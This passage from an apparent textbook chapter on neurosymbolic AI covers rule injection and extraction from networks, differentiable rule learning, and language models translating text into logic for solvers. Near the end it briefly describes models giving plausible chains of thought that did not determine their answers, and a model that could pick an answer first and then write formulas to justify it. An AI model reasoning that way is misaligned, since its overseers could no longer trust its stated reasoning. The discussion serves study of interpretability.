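Wrong rules can also keep a network from learning. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) gave KBANN 15 faulty versions of the rule for an artificial puzzle. With seven of them, the network could not learn even its training examples, although a network with random starting weights reliably learned the puzzle when trained on 47% of all cases.

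### CILP and rules that feed each other

KBANN does not accept rules that form a cycle, such as "A if B" and "B if A". CILP, which Garcez and Zaverucha (1999) introduced in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*, removes this restriction by feeding the network's outputs back into its inputs.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) explain the idea in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*. One pass through the network applies every rule once. Logicians write this step as T_P, where P is the set of rules. If M records which statements are currently true, T_P(M) makes a statement true exactly when P contains a rule for it whose conditions all hold in M. Take the rules

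```
red_light.
stop  :- red_light.
brake :- stop.
```

The first line is a fact, a rule with no conditions. If every statement starts as false, the first pass makes "red light" true, the second adds "stop" and the third adds "brake". A fourth pass changes nothing, so the network has reached a fixed point, which contains everything that follows from the rules.

Rules without cycles always lead to a fixed point, but rules with cycles may not. With the rules "go if not stop" and "stop if not go", "go" and "stop" both start as false, become true on the first pass and false on the second, and keep alternating forever.

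### What propositional networks lose

KBANN and the original CILP handle propositional logic, which has no variables, so each statement needs its own unit. A rule with variables must be copied once for every choice of objects. The grandparent rule mentions three people, so a family of three needs 3³ = 27 copies. The biblical family tree, with 1,972 people, would need about 7.7 billion.

The copies also learn separately unless a designer ties their weights together. Without tied weights, examples about Ann, Bob and Cy have no effect on the rule for another family, even though the written rule applies to everyone. The quantifiers "every" and "some" cause the same problem. "No pedestrian is in the road" becomes a long "and" over all the pedestrians for whom the network has units, and it does not cover any others.

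If the set of objects is infinite, no finite network can give each statement its own unit. D'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that most modern methods for logic with variables therefore use distributed representations, which are harder for people to read.

### Reading rules out, one unit at a time

Suppose the training data for the dashcam unit include drivers who stop for pedestrians. The link from "pedestrian" started near zero, and after training the weights might be

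red light 4.2, pedestrian 4.1, emergency −3.9, with a threshold of 2

The simplest way to extract rules is to search for sets of inputs that are enough to make the unit fire. "Red light" alone exceeds the threshold by 2.2, but an emergency subtracts 3.9, so the rule needs "not emergency". The same holds for "pedestrian". A red light and a pedestrian together exceed the threshold by 6.3, and an emergency can't cancel that. The search returns three rules:

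```
stop :- red_light, not emergency.
stop :- pedestrian, not emergency.
stop :- red_light, pedestrian.
```

An engineer who reads the extracted rules will notice that when an officer waves cars through and a pedestrian is in front of the car, the car stops only if the light is also red. Perhaps the training data contained no pedestrians during emergencies. Ordinary test images might not contain any either, so accuracy on those images would not reveal the fault.

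This kind of search quickly becomes impractical. A unit with five inputs of weight 2 and a threshold of 5 fires when any three inputs are on, because three inputs total 6 and two total only 4. There are ten ways to choose three inputs out of five, so the search returns ten rules. For 20 inputs of weight 2 and a threshold of 19, it returns 184,756. The number of sets to consider doubles with every added input, and KBANN's promoter network has 228 inputs. Saito and Nakano, who published a search of this kind in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

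A single sentence can replace all ten rules in the smaller example: "at least 3 of these 5". Towell and Shavlik designed an extraction method around such M-of-N rules. For each unit, it works as follows:

1. Group inputs with similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that can't change whether the unit fires, or never do so on the training examples.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed.
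5. Write the result as a rule that counts true conditions, and simplify it where possible.

For example, a unit might have three inputs with an average weight of 6.1, four with an average weight of 1.1, and a threshold of 10.9. One large input and all four small ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold. Two large inputs add up to 12.2, which is above it. The small inputs therefore never change the result, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 large inputs". The three dashcam rules also reduce to one, "at least 2 of red light, pedestrian, and no emergency".

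Both searches assume that each unit's output is close to 0 or 1 and that training has not changed what the units mean. The second assumption is reasonable for a network that started from named rules, and Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable. It doesn't apply to a network that started with random weights, because its hidden units never had names.

### Asking the network instead

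In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik avoid looking at the weights at all. Their program, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box and builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. It proceeds as follows:

1. Have the network label the training examples.
2. Choose the branch where another question could most improve the match with the network.
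3. Generate more cases that would reach that branch and have the network label them, until there are at least 1,000.
4. Add the question that best separates the network's different answers. It can be an M-of-N question.
5. Repeat until each branch almost always gets the same answer from the network, or until the tree reaches a size limit.

For step 2, TREPAN scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. If 40% of cases reach a branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 10% of them, the branch scores 0.04. A branch that only 10% of cases reach, but where the two disagree on half, scores 0.05, so TREPAN adds the next question there.

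Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples near the bottom of a tree. Four questions that each split 303 patients evenly would leave about 19 in each branch. TREPAN can always generate more cases, because the network labels them. But it draws each feature's value separately, so it may generate scenes that can't occur, such as a red light where there is no traffic light. Part of the tree may then describe how the network handles impossible scenes.

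TREPAN works with any kind of classifier, but the questions in its tree are only as readable as the classifier's inputs. For a network that takes pixels, the questions would be about individual pixels. In a system like the dashcam, it makes more sense to apply TREPAN to the part that turns concepts into actions.

### Fidelity, accuracy and length

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the extracted rules give the correct answer. Fidelity is the share in which they give the same answer as the network, right or wrong. On any one set of cases,

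|accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network| ≤ 1 − fidelity

because the rules and the network can only differ in correctness when they give different answers. The reverse does not hold. Two models with 90% accuracy may make their mistakes on different cases and disagree 20% of the time.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the training data:

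| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree, TREPAN / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

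The trees were 1.4 to 3 points less accurate than the networks. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed in 14.3% of cases, and judging by their accuracies, the tree was right in about 40% of those. The tree may be accurate enough for prediction, but it disagrees with the network too often to be relied on for auditing the network.

Counting questions also makes TREPAN's trees look slightly simpler than they are, because a single M-of-N question can contain many conditions. TREPAN's ten questions for protein-coding DNA contain 36 conditions in total, while C4.5's 155 questions contain one each. TREPAN's tree is still much shorter on that task, but for heart disease it has more conditions than C4.5's, 20.8 compared with 17.5.

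Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules had a fidelity of 99% on the promoter training examples and 93% on the second DNA task. Their version of the set-by-set search reached 87% and 86%, with 322 and 364 rules. The M-of-N method extracted nine rules from one promoter network with about 3,000 links. These rules omitted the original rules' conditions on the twist of the DNA molecule, which suggested that the twist mattered less than biologists had proposed.

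Shorter rules can be more accurate. On the second DNA task, the M-of-N rules made slightly fewer errors on new cases than the network they came from. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to removing weak links, which also removes accidental patterns that the network had memorized. In such a case, raising the rules' fidelity to the network would make them less accurate.

The nine promoter rules are short but not simple. To apply one of them, a reader has to count the matches in three groups of DNA letters, multiply the counts by 3.8, 3.0 and −3.0, add the results and check whether the total exceeds 10. Neither study ran experiments to test whether people can use rules like this.

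Rules can also have high fidelity without faithfully explaining the network. Suppose the car ahead has its brake lamps on in every test image with a red light and in no others. A rule about red lights would have perfect fidelity even if the network responded only to brake lamps. Measuring fidelity on those images wouldn't reveal the mistake, but TREPAN can generate cases that separate the lights from the lamps if both are among its inputs.

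Rules also go out of date when the network learns something new. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, lists this drift among the typical problems in deployment. Of the 273 studies it covers, 79 extracted rules or other symbols from networks, 71 put symbolic knowledge into them, and 123 built hybrids. Work on extraction has levelled off since 2020, while the other two kinds have grown.

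### Learning readable rules directly

If a system learns rules in written form, nobody has to extract them afterwards. Inductive logic programming learns such rules by searching for ones that imply the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In classical versions, one mislabelled example can rule out the correct rule. Evans and Grefenstette (2017) made the search differentiable in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, so that training can weigh a mislabelled example against the others.

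Take the family in which Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cy's parent. The task is to learn "grandparent" from examples. First, a designer supplies a rule template, such as "two conditions, with one extra person z". The program lists the rules that fit the template. Suppose there are only three:

1. Parent(x, z) ∧ Parent(z, y) → Grandparent(x, y)
2. Parent(z, x) ∧ Parent(y, z) → Grandparent(x, y)
3. Parent(x, z) ∧ Parent(y, z) → Grandparent(x, y)

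Each rule has an adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. At first all the weights are 1/3. The program applies every rule to the known facts and averages the conclusions using these weights. For Ann and Cy, the first rule gives 1 and the others give 0, so the prediction is 1/3.

The correct label is 1, and its predicted probability is 1/3. The derivative of the log of this probability with respect to the scores is 2/3 for the first rule and −1/3 for each of the others, so training raises the first rule's score and lowers the rest. After one step of size 1, the first rule's weight is 0.58. When training ends, the program prints the rule with the highest weight. For recursive relations such as "ancestor", it applies the rules several times, so that conclusions from one round can be premises in the next.

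The printed rule matches what the model computes only if its weight is close to 1. If two rules have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the model uses a mixture of both, and the first rule printed alone gives different answers from the model in some cases. Fidelity measures this same gap for extracted rules.

Templates keep the search manageable, but the designer has to know roughly what the answer looks like. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) notes that each rule in Evans and Grefenstette's system must have exactly two conditions. "Great-grandparent" needs three parent links, so the system has to invent a helper relation for two of them. The helper is "grandparent", but the program would give it a name like "pred1", and the reader would have to work out what it means.

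The number of candidate rules also grows fast. With ten relations and three variables, there are 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 possible conditions, and so 4,005 candidate rules that combine two different conditions. The system defines each learned relation by two rules and keeps a weight for every pair of candidates. If each rule can be any of the 4,005, one relation needs about 16 million weights.

### Soft matching of symbols

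Neural theorem provers, which Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel introduced in 2017, work backwards from a question to the facts, as Prolog does. Prolog can only match identical names, but a neural theorem prover gives every name a vector and scores each match between 0 and 1 by how close the vectors are. "Inhibits" might match "targets" with a score of 0.8, so the fact that aspirin targets PTGS1 would support the answer that aspirin inhibits it.

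To learn rules, the prover needs templates with blanks, such as

#1(x, y) ← #2(x, z) ∧ #3(z, y)

Each blank has a vector of its own that training can move. Suppose the question is whether aspirin treats headaches, and the data link aspirin to a gene and the gene to headaches. The prover goes through these steps:

1. It matches "treats" with blank #1, with a score of 0.9.
2. It replaces the question with two smaller ones: which z has relation #2 to aspirin, and does that z have relation #3 to headaches?
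3. It matches the first smaller question with "targets(aspirin, PTGS1)", with a score of 0.8, and the second with "associates(PTGS1, headache)", with a score of 0.7.
4. It scores the whole proof by its weakest match, 0.7, and the answer by its best proof.

Training moves the vectors to raise the scores of known facts and lower those of false ones. After training, a program replaces each blank with the closest real name. In the example, this gives the same rule about drugs, genes and symptoms that AnyBURL found. A person can then read the rule and check the proof step by step. However, the name only approximates the vector, so if blank #2 lies halfway between "targets" and "binds", either name will be misleading.

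Soft matching is slow because every fact matches every question to some degree. For a rule with two conditions, the prover may have to try every pair of facts, which means a million pairs for 1,000 facts and ten billion for 100,000. In 2020, Pasquale Minervini and colleagues published a faster version that considers only the facts closest to each question. It handles much larger databases but can miss a proof that depends on a more distant match.

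### What newer systems have improved

Several systems are designed to work without templates. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes one, dNL-ILP, which learns which conditions belong in a rule instead of choosing from a list of complete rules.

*ANDRE* (2026) also learns without templates and addresses a weakness of fuzzy operators that multiply truth values. If a rule has ten conditions, each true to degree 0.9, the product is only 0.35, and training signals shrink similarly. The minimum is still 0.9, so ANDRE uses an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each input, to approximate the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". It reliably recovered correct rules from noisy and probabilistic data, and its predictions on standard tests and large knowledge bases matched or exceeded those of earlier methods.

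Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, drop the requirement that rules be differentiable. Their system starts with no rules and an untrained network. In each generation it makes many copies of itself. Some copies get a new rule with random conditions, and others get a version of the latest rule with one condition removed. The system then trains each copy's network, using abduction to find which concepts would explain the correct answers, and usually keeps a copy that has improved.

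Later rules override earlier ones, so a dashcam system could learn "red light implies stop" and then add the exception "red light and officer waving implies not stop". An engineer can add exceptions the same way, without rewriting the older rules.

In 150 runs with 30 hidden sets of rules, the median share of correct answers was close to 100%. The approach takes much more computing than training an ordinary network to similar accuracy, which Thoma and colleagues describe as a trade-off for interpretability. The experiments used only propositional rules that lead to the answer without intermediate conclusions. The system therefore avoids the problem of differentiability but still loses variables.

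### When a network encodes a formula

The word "encodes" needs a definition, because anyone with enough freedom in naming the units can read any rule into any network. If someone defines the "emergency" unit as on when there is no emergency, the same weights of 4 and −4 mean "stop if red light and emergency". D'Avila Garcez and Odense therefore make the mapping between the network's states and logical interpretations an explicit part of any claim that a network encodes a rule. The mapping also has to suit the data, because otherwise, as they point out, every network represents all possible knowledge.

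Once the mapping is fixed, the next step is to look at which states the network ends up in. In one example, a network has one unit for A and one for B. From any starting point, it eventually alternates between both units on and both units off. "A if and only if B" is true in both states, so the network can naturally be said to encode this formula. "A or B" is false when both units are off, so the network does not encode that formula.

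A stricter test would also require the network to reach every interpretation that makes the formula true. A network that always ends up with both units on satisfies "A if and only if B", but it never reaches the interpretation in which both are false, so it is better described as encoding "A and B".

In the dashcam case, the inputs are fixed and the network settles after one pass. The original unit gives the right value of "stop" for all four combinations of red light and emergency, so it encodes "stop if and only if red light and not emergency". After training, it also fires for a pedestrian when there is no red light, so it no longer encodes that formula, even though the weight from "red light" has barely changed. An engineer who checks only the weights that came from a rule can't tell whether the network still encodes it.

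Some networks encode a formula whatever their weights are. If a network has one output for each colour of a traffic light and always selects the highest, it can never predict red and green together. This would enforce one of ROAD-R's constraints without training.

Other results show that whole families of networks are equivalent to a logic. For example, d'Avila Garcez and Odense cite a proof that transformers correspond to first-order logic with an added "most of" quantifier. Such a proof guarantees that each network has an equivalent formula, but it may not provide a practical way to find that formula, which could be too long to read.

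### Losses in each direction

KBANN can guarantee that the network matches the rules only before training. D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that the original knowledge may fade or disappear as training continues, even if it is correct. Throughout training, penalty methods such as semantic loss penalize the network for breaking the rules, but they don't guarantee that it will follow them either.

KBANN has two defences. An engineer can freeze the weights of selected rules, which protects those rules but prevents training from correcting them. Towell and Shavlik also describe a penalty for moving a weight away from its starting value. If a weight changes by d, the penalty is

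λ · d² / (1 + d²)

where λ sets its strength. One change of 4 costs 0.94λ, while eight changes of 0.5 cost 1.6λ in total. The penalty therefore favours a few large revisions, which are easier to read as changes to rules. Towell and Shavlik did not use it in their own 1994 experiments.

Training can also combine separate rules in one unit. KBANN cannot add units during training, so if the original set lacks a rule, an existing unit may come to encode the missing rule as well as its own. The unit's name then describes only part of what it does, and an engineer can no longer delete one rule without affecting the other.

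Extracting rules from a network loses the combined effect of weak links. Twenty links with a weight of 0.15 each look negligible beside a weight of 4, but together they can add 3 to a unit's input, which is more than the unit's threshold of 2. Towell and Shavlik attribute most differences between their extracted rules and the networks to such links.

These differences are concentrated in the cases where the network is wrong. When a network classified a training example correctly, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer 98% of the time on promoters and 95% on the second DNA task. When the network was wrong, they gave the same answer only 10% and 31% of the time. The promoter networks made very few mistakes on their training examples, so the 10% figure comes from few cases. Even so, an engineer who extracts rules to explain a particular mistake should first run them on that case, because they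 may well give the correct answer.

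## Translating ordinary language into logic

KBANN and CILP start from rules already written in logical form, but most human knowledge exists only as ordinary text. Translating a statement from ordinary language into a formal logic or a program is called formalization. Since 2023, many researchers have used language models to write the formulas and a program called a solver to deduce what follows from them. The deduction is as reliable as in any logic program, but the translation is statistical inference and can be wrong.

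### From a sentence to an answer

Suppose the rule for a car park is "only residents may park", and someone asks whether Ben, who is not a resident, may park there. A typical system takes five steps:

1. The language model chooses predicates, which are named properties and relations. Here it needs Resident(x) and MayPark(x).
2. It translates the premises into ∀x (MayPark(x) → Resident(x)) and ¬Resident(Ben), where ∀x means "for every x". It translates the question into MayPark(Ben).
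3. The solver tries to prove MayPark(Ben) and then its negation. It succeeds with the negation, because anyone who may park is a resident and Ben is not.
4. If the solver cannot run a formula, it returns an error message, and the language model rewrites the formula.
5. The language model or a fixed template turns the result into "No, Ben may not park."

The choice of predicates limits what the system can represent. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give three acceptable translations of "every student passed some exam". One uses a relation between students and exams, another uses a single property, PassedSomeExam(x), and the third adds grades. With PassedSomeExam, the system cannot record which exam a student passed.

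The solver also doesn't use the meanings of the names, so it would reach the same conclusion about Ben if the predicates were called P1 and P2. Brunello and colleagues therefore define a full formalization as the formulas, a list of symbols, the intended meaning of each symbol in words, and any background facts. Most published systems output only the formulas.

### Logic-LM and LINC

Two systems established the design in 2023. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model the grammar of a formal language and a few examples pairing sentences with formulas. It used four formal languages, each with its own solver, for different kinds of problem. With GPT-4, Logic-LM correctly answered 78.9% of the questions in FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems written by experts. GPT-4 alone scored 70.6% when it wrote out its reasoning in words (a chain of thought).

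On AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, Logic-LM scored 43.0%, compared with 35.1% for chain of thought. But only 32.6% of GPT-4's translations ran, and Logic-LM used a chain of thought for the rest. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Logic-LM scored 19.6% without this fallback, so more than half of its correct answers came from chains of thought.

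LINC (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) translates each problem into logic ten times, discards the translations that do not run, and takes a majority vote among the solver's answers. With GPT-4 it reached 98.3% on ProofWriter, a set of synthetic rule puzzles. On FOLIO it scored 72.5%, which was not significantly different from the 75.3% for chain-of-thought prompting.

The two methods made different mistakes on FOLIO. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the chain of thought. But LINC answered "uncertain" too often and found only 60% of the true and false conclusions, while the chain of thought found 75%. Olausson and colleagues also had the models write formulas and then predict the answer without a solver. This did not appear to help, so LINC's gains came mainly from the solver.

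### Results with newer models

Ni and colleagues' system, Draft-and-Prune, first writes up to 20 plans in ordinary language for each question and then writes a program from each plan. It discards any program that makes none of the answer options correct, or more than one, and takes a vote among the rest. The table gives accuracy on AR-LSAT, with 20 plans for GPT-4o and ten for the other models:

| Language model | Chain of thought | Draft-and-Prune |
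|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 78.0% |
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 93.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7% | 95.4% |

Ni and colleagues found eight wrong labels and one mismatched question among the 230 test items, so a perfect system would score about 96%. Kimi-K2.5 essentially reaches that limit without a solver. For puzzles like these, a solver no longer makes the best models more accurate, and the main reason to use one is that people and programs can check its steps.

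Discarding programs accounted for most of the improvement with GPT-4, raising accuracy from 45% to 78%. This works because each exam question has exactly one right answer. A question about a real contract may have several right answers or none, so a system could not safely discard programs on that basis.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the language model translates "only residents may park" as "all residents may park":

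∀x (Resident(x) → MayPark(x))

Ana is a resident, so the solver derives MayPark(Ana). The proof is valid, but the original rule does not entitle Ana to park, because residents might also need a permit. The two formulas give these answers:

| Question | "Only residents may park" | "All residents may park" |
|---|---|---|
| May Ana, a resident, park? | Unknown | Yes |
| May Ben, a non-resident, park? | No | Unknown |
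| Is it possible that Ana may park? | Yes | Yes |

For the last question, the wrong formula gives the right answer. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, call this verdict-preserving unfaithfulness. Checking only the solver's answer cannot detect it, so accuracy measured this way can overstate how often translations are right.

### How often translations fail

Some formulas do not run. Olausson and colleagues found syntax errors in 38% of translations by StarCoder+, a small open model, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's. The most common error was using one symbol in two incompatible ways. For example, "Summer" is a property in Summer(July4) but a thing in Loves(Alex, Summer). In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured rates among newer open-weight models from 3.9% for Gemma 4 31B to 62.8% for Mistral NeMo.

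The solver reports these errors itself, so they are the easiest to catch. Its error messages help a model write a formula the solver accepts, but that formula may still misstate the text. In Logic-LM, repair raised the share of GPT-4's FOLIO translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among those that ran fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. When Ni and colleagues tested single attempts by GPT-4o on AR-LSAT, allowing two rounds of repair raised accuracy from 36.1% to 45.7%, but allowing a third lowered it to 36.5%, even though slightly more programs ran.

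Other formulas run but change the meaning. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists typical errors, such as dropping "for every", inventing a premise, or using "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which the solver treats as unrelated predicates. In Ni and colleagues' test without repair, 88% of GPT-4o's programs ran, but only 41% of those gave the right answer. Probably more than 59% of the programs that ran were mistranslated, because a wrong program can pick the right option by luck. On ProofWriter, whose sentences are short and regular, GPT-4 got 97.7% of questions right in a single attempt.

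Singh and colleagues measured changes of meaning directly by comparing translations with reference formulas. Of 950 translations, 260 (27%) gave the same verdict as the reference but were not equivalent to it. The researchers had already removed translations that failed to run, so a user would encounter a different rate.

A translation can also leave out a background fact that seems too obvious to mention. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read the book "Walden". The solver cannot derive that Harry gained knowledge, because the translation has no formula for the fact that Harry is a person.

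None of these studies gives a separate rate for missing facts. The best indirect sign is that LINC answered "uncertain" to 57% of FOLIO questions, compared with 41% for chain of thought. Poorly chosen predicates also account for part of that gap. For example, GPT-4 used the single symbol NaziGermanPolitician for one person, so the solver could not derive that the person was German.

An answer of "uncertain" is a fairly safe failure. Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false, so the same omission there would produce a definite "no".

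### Catching a changed meaning

A solver can test whether two formulas are equivalent by looking for a case that satisfies one and breaks the other, in both directions. For the parking rules it would find two:

- a resident who may not park, which "only residents may park" allows and "all residents may park" forbids
- a non-resident who may park, which "all residents may park" allows and "only residents may park" forbids

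The car park's manager could say which of these cases is acceptable without reading any logic. But the test requires a second formula that uses the same predicates, and a user who already had a correct formula would not need a translation. A system can compare two independent translations instead, although it will miss any error they share.

Back-translation checks a formula without needing a second one. A language model turns the formula back into ordinary language, and a program compares the result with the original text. Singh and colleagues measured how well this separates correct translations from wrong ones that give the same verdict. The probability that back-translation rated a correct translation above a wrong one was only 0.578, compared with 0.5 for guessing, although the team was testing a rival method. One possible reason for the low score is that a model may translate the wrong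 parking formula as "residents may park", which looks close to the original.

Their own checker is a language model trained on translations that a solver had compared with references. Once trained, it needs only the original text and the formula. It scored 0.950 on the same data, but its scores on unfamiliar styles of problem ranged from 0.642 to 0.964. A full system built around the checker improved the accuracy of final answers by 11.3 percentage points, but generating five translations and voting accounted for 9.3 of those points alone.

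Human review is the usual last resort, but experts make mistakes too. Olausson and colleagues found errors in 22 of the 204 expert-written FOLIO problems they planned to use. This count doesn't measure how well people without training in logic can check formulas.

### Writing the rules for a neural-symbolic system

In question answering, a bad translation spoils one answer. If a language model writes the rule for the dashcam system, an error affects every image. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this use on 18 tasks, including ROAD-R's driving constraints, Sudoku and the addition of handwritten digits. Their procedure was as follows:

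1. Give a language model a description of the constraint and a list of the concepts with their meanings.
2. Have it write the constraint in one of five formats, such as Python code or the numeric format that logic solvers read.
3. Compile the constraint into a circuit.
4. Train a neural network with the circuit on top, so that outputs the constraint forbids get zero probability.

The researchers supplied the concepts, so the study did not test whether a model can choose good predicates or whether a network grounds them correctly.

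To score a formula, they counted the combinations of truth values it allows. With one person and two predicates, "is a resident" and "may park", there are four combinations. "Only residents may park" and "all residents may park" each allow three, but they share only two. If the second is given as a translation of the first, its precision is 2/3, because two of the three combinations it allows are correct. Its recall is also 2/3, because it allows two of the three combinations it should. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is therefore 0.67, even though the translation reverses the rule.

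The best model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.786 across formats and prompts. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.706 and the older Gemma 3 27B only 0.040. Detailed descriptions raised the average over all models from 0.33 to 0.46. Models averaged 0.58 when they wrote code for CPMpy, a Python library for constraints, but 0.36 in the numeric format, even though that format led to the fewest syntax errors.

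Under the best settings, 16 of gpt-oss-120b's 18 formulas were exactly equivalent to the experts' formulas. Of the other two, the one for ROAD-R allowed 3% more combinations than it should, and the one for finding routes on Warcraft maps allowed 75% more. Two smaller models failed on six and seven of the tasks.

A formula that is too strict rules out some correct outputs. For a puzzle about patterns of shapes, Qwen3 8B wrote a formula that kept only 2% of the valid combinations, and the trained system's F1 was 0.70 instead of 0.81. A formula that is too permissive does less damage because the network can learn from data to avoid the extra combinations, but the system loses the guarantee of zero violations.

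On average, systems with generated formulas had F1 scores within 0.03 of those with expert formulas. The comparison is too noisy to show the effect of small translation errors. With gpt-oss-120b's formulas, F1 was 0.09 lower on ROAD-R, where the formula was wrong, but also 0.09 lower on another task where the formula was equivalent to the experts'.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a finished proof, which is a narrower job than a solver's. In November 2026, an AI system from the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. If the output of such a polynomial varies by a fixed amount, at least one bit must have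 a noticeable influence on it. The minimum influence depends on d and not on the length of the string. The theorem rules out a class of very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data.

Lean verified the proof, and human experts then worked through it. According to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were preparing a shorter version for other mathematicians. They wanted to know why the conclusion is true, which steps matter and whether the method works elsewhere. Aaronson mentions a 2019 proof attempt that turned out to be fallacious. A checker would have rejected it without anyone having to find the flaw.

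Computers often check proofs long before people understand them. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

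Trusting the result doesn't require reading all those lines, but someone must read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. If the definition of "influence" were wrong, Lean could certify a valid proof of a different theorem, as the solver did with the parking rule. A proof checker therefore greatly reduces how much people must check, but it does not eliminate translation errors.

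### Solver traces and chains of thought

A solver's trace and a chain of thought can look similar, since both list steps that end in an answer. The trace records the deduction that produced the answer. Anyone can test this by removing the premise "Ana is a resident" and rerunning the solver, which changes the answer from "yes" to "unknown".

A chain of thought is text that a model generates before its answer, but the answer does not have to follow from it. In one of Olausson and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 wrote that the premises gave no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, but then answered "false" instead of "uncertain", a mistake that a careful reader can catch.

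When a chain of reasoning looks sound, it is harder to notice that something else determined the answer. Yang cites work by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, who asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments, such as a tendency to answer "yes", determined the answers. A reader who saw only one of the two chains would have no reason to suspect this.

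Still, what a model writes can affect what it does next. GPT-4's accuracy on AR-LSAT rose from 36.4% to 41.8% when it wrote a plan in words before its program. A chain of thought is useful evidence about an answer, but weaker than a trace.

As in Chen's solver system, a trace covers only the deduction. The language model could choose an answer first and then write formulas that lead to it. Logic-LM's fallback answers have no trace, and an answer from LINC may rest on six of ten translations that differ from one another, so no single trace explains it. A useful log would show each formula beside its source sentence, whether the solver produced the answer, and how many translations disagreed.

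## Recovering symbolic structure from a network trained without it

In a system such as LINC, people can read the solver's steps, but the language model that writes the formulas still works with vectors, long lists of numbers that nobody designed to hold symbols. However, language models do well at logic, arithmetic and code, where the arrangement of symbols matters, so their vectors must record that arrangement somehow. If researchers could work out how, people might be able to read an ordinary network's internal states without rebuilding it as a hybrid.

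### Single features and sparse autoencoders

Most work on this problem assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give one formal version, in which a network's internal vector h is the sum of one vector for each concept present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding these concept vectors when nobody knows in advance what they are. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each internal vector x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual training loss as

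‖x − x̂‖² + λ · sparsity

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and the second term penalizes the use of many entries. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate an entry and gives it a name, such as "red".

A plain sum has the binding problem unless the autoencoder has a separate entry for each combination, such as "red light". *Tree SAE* (2026) explains why training can favour such combined entries. A single entry for "red triangle" can rebuild the vector just as accurately as separate entries for "red" and "triangle", with a smaller penalty.

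The effects of well-named entries may not be additive either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make two features reinforce or suppress each other, and that standard evaluations do not measure this. An engineer who knows the effect of each feature may therefore mispredict their combined effect.

### How DISCOVER works

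McCoy and colleagues test a more structured hypothesis, that networks learn to store fillers bound to roles, as in a tensor product representation. They call their method DISCOVER. Their first example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. Its encoder compresses the list into 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from those numbers alone, so they must contain both the letters and their order. The method has five steps:

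1. Propose fillers and roles. For the list Q M Z C, the fillers are the letters, and the roles could be positions counted from the left.
2. Write the network's vector as W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b. Here each filler and role vector has 20 numbers, so each product is a table of 400 numbers, and W and b convert the summed table into 64.
3. Keep the network fixed and adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
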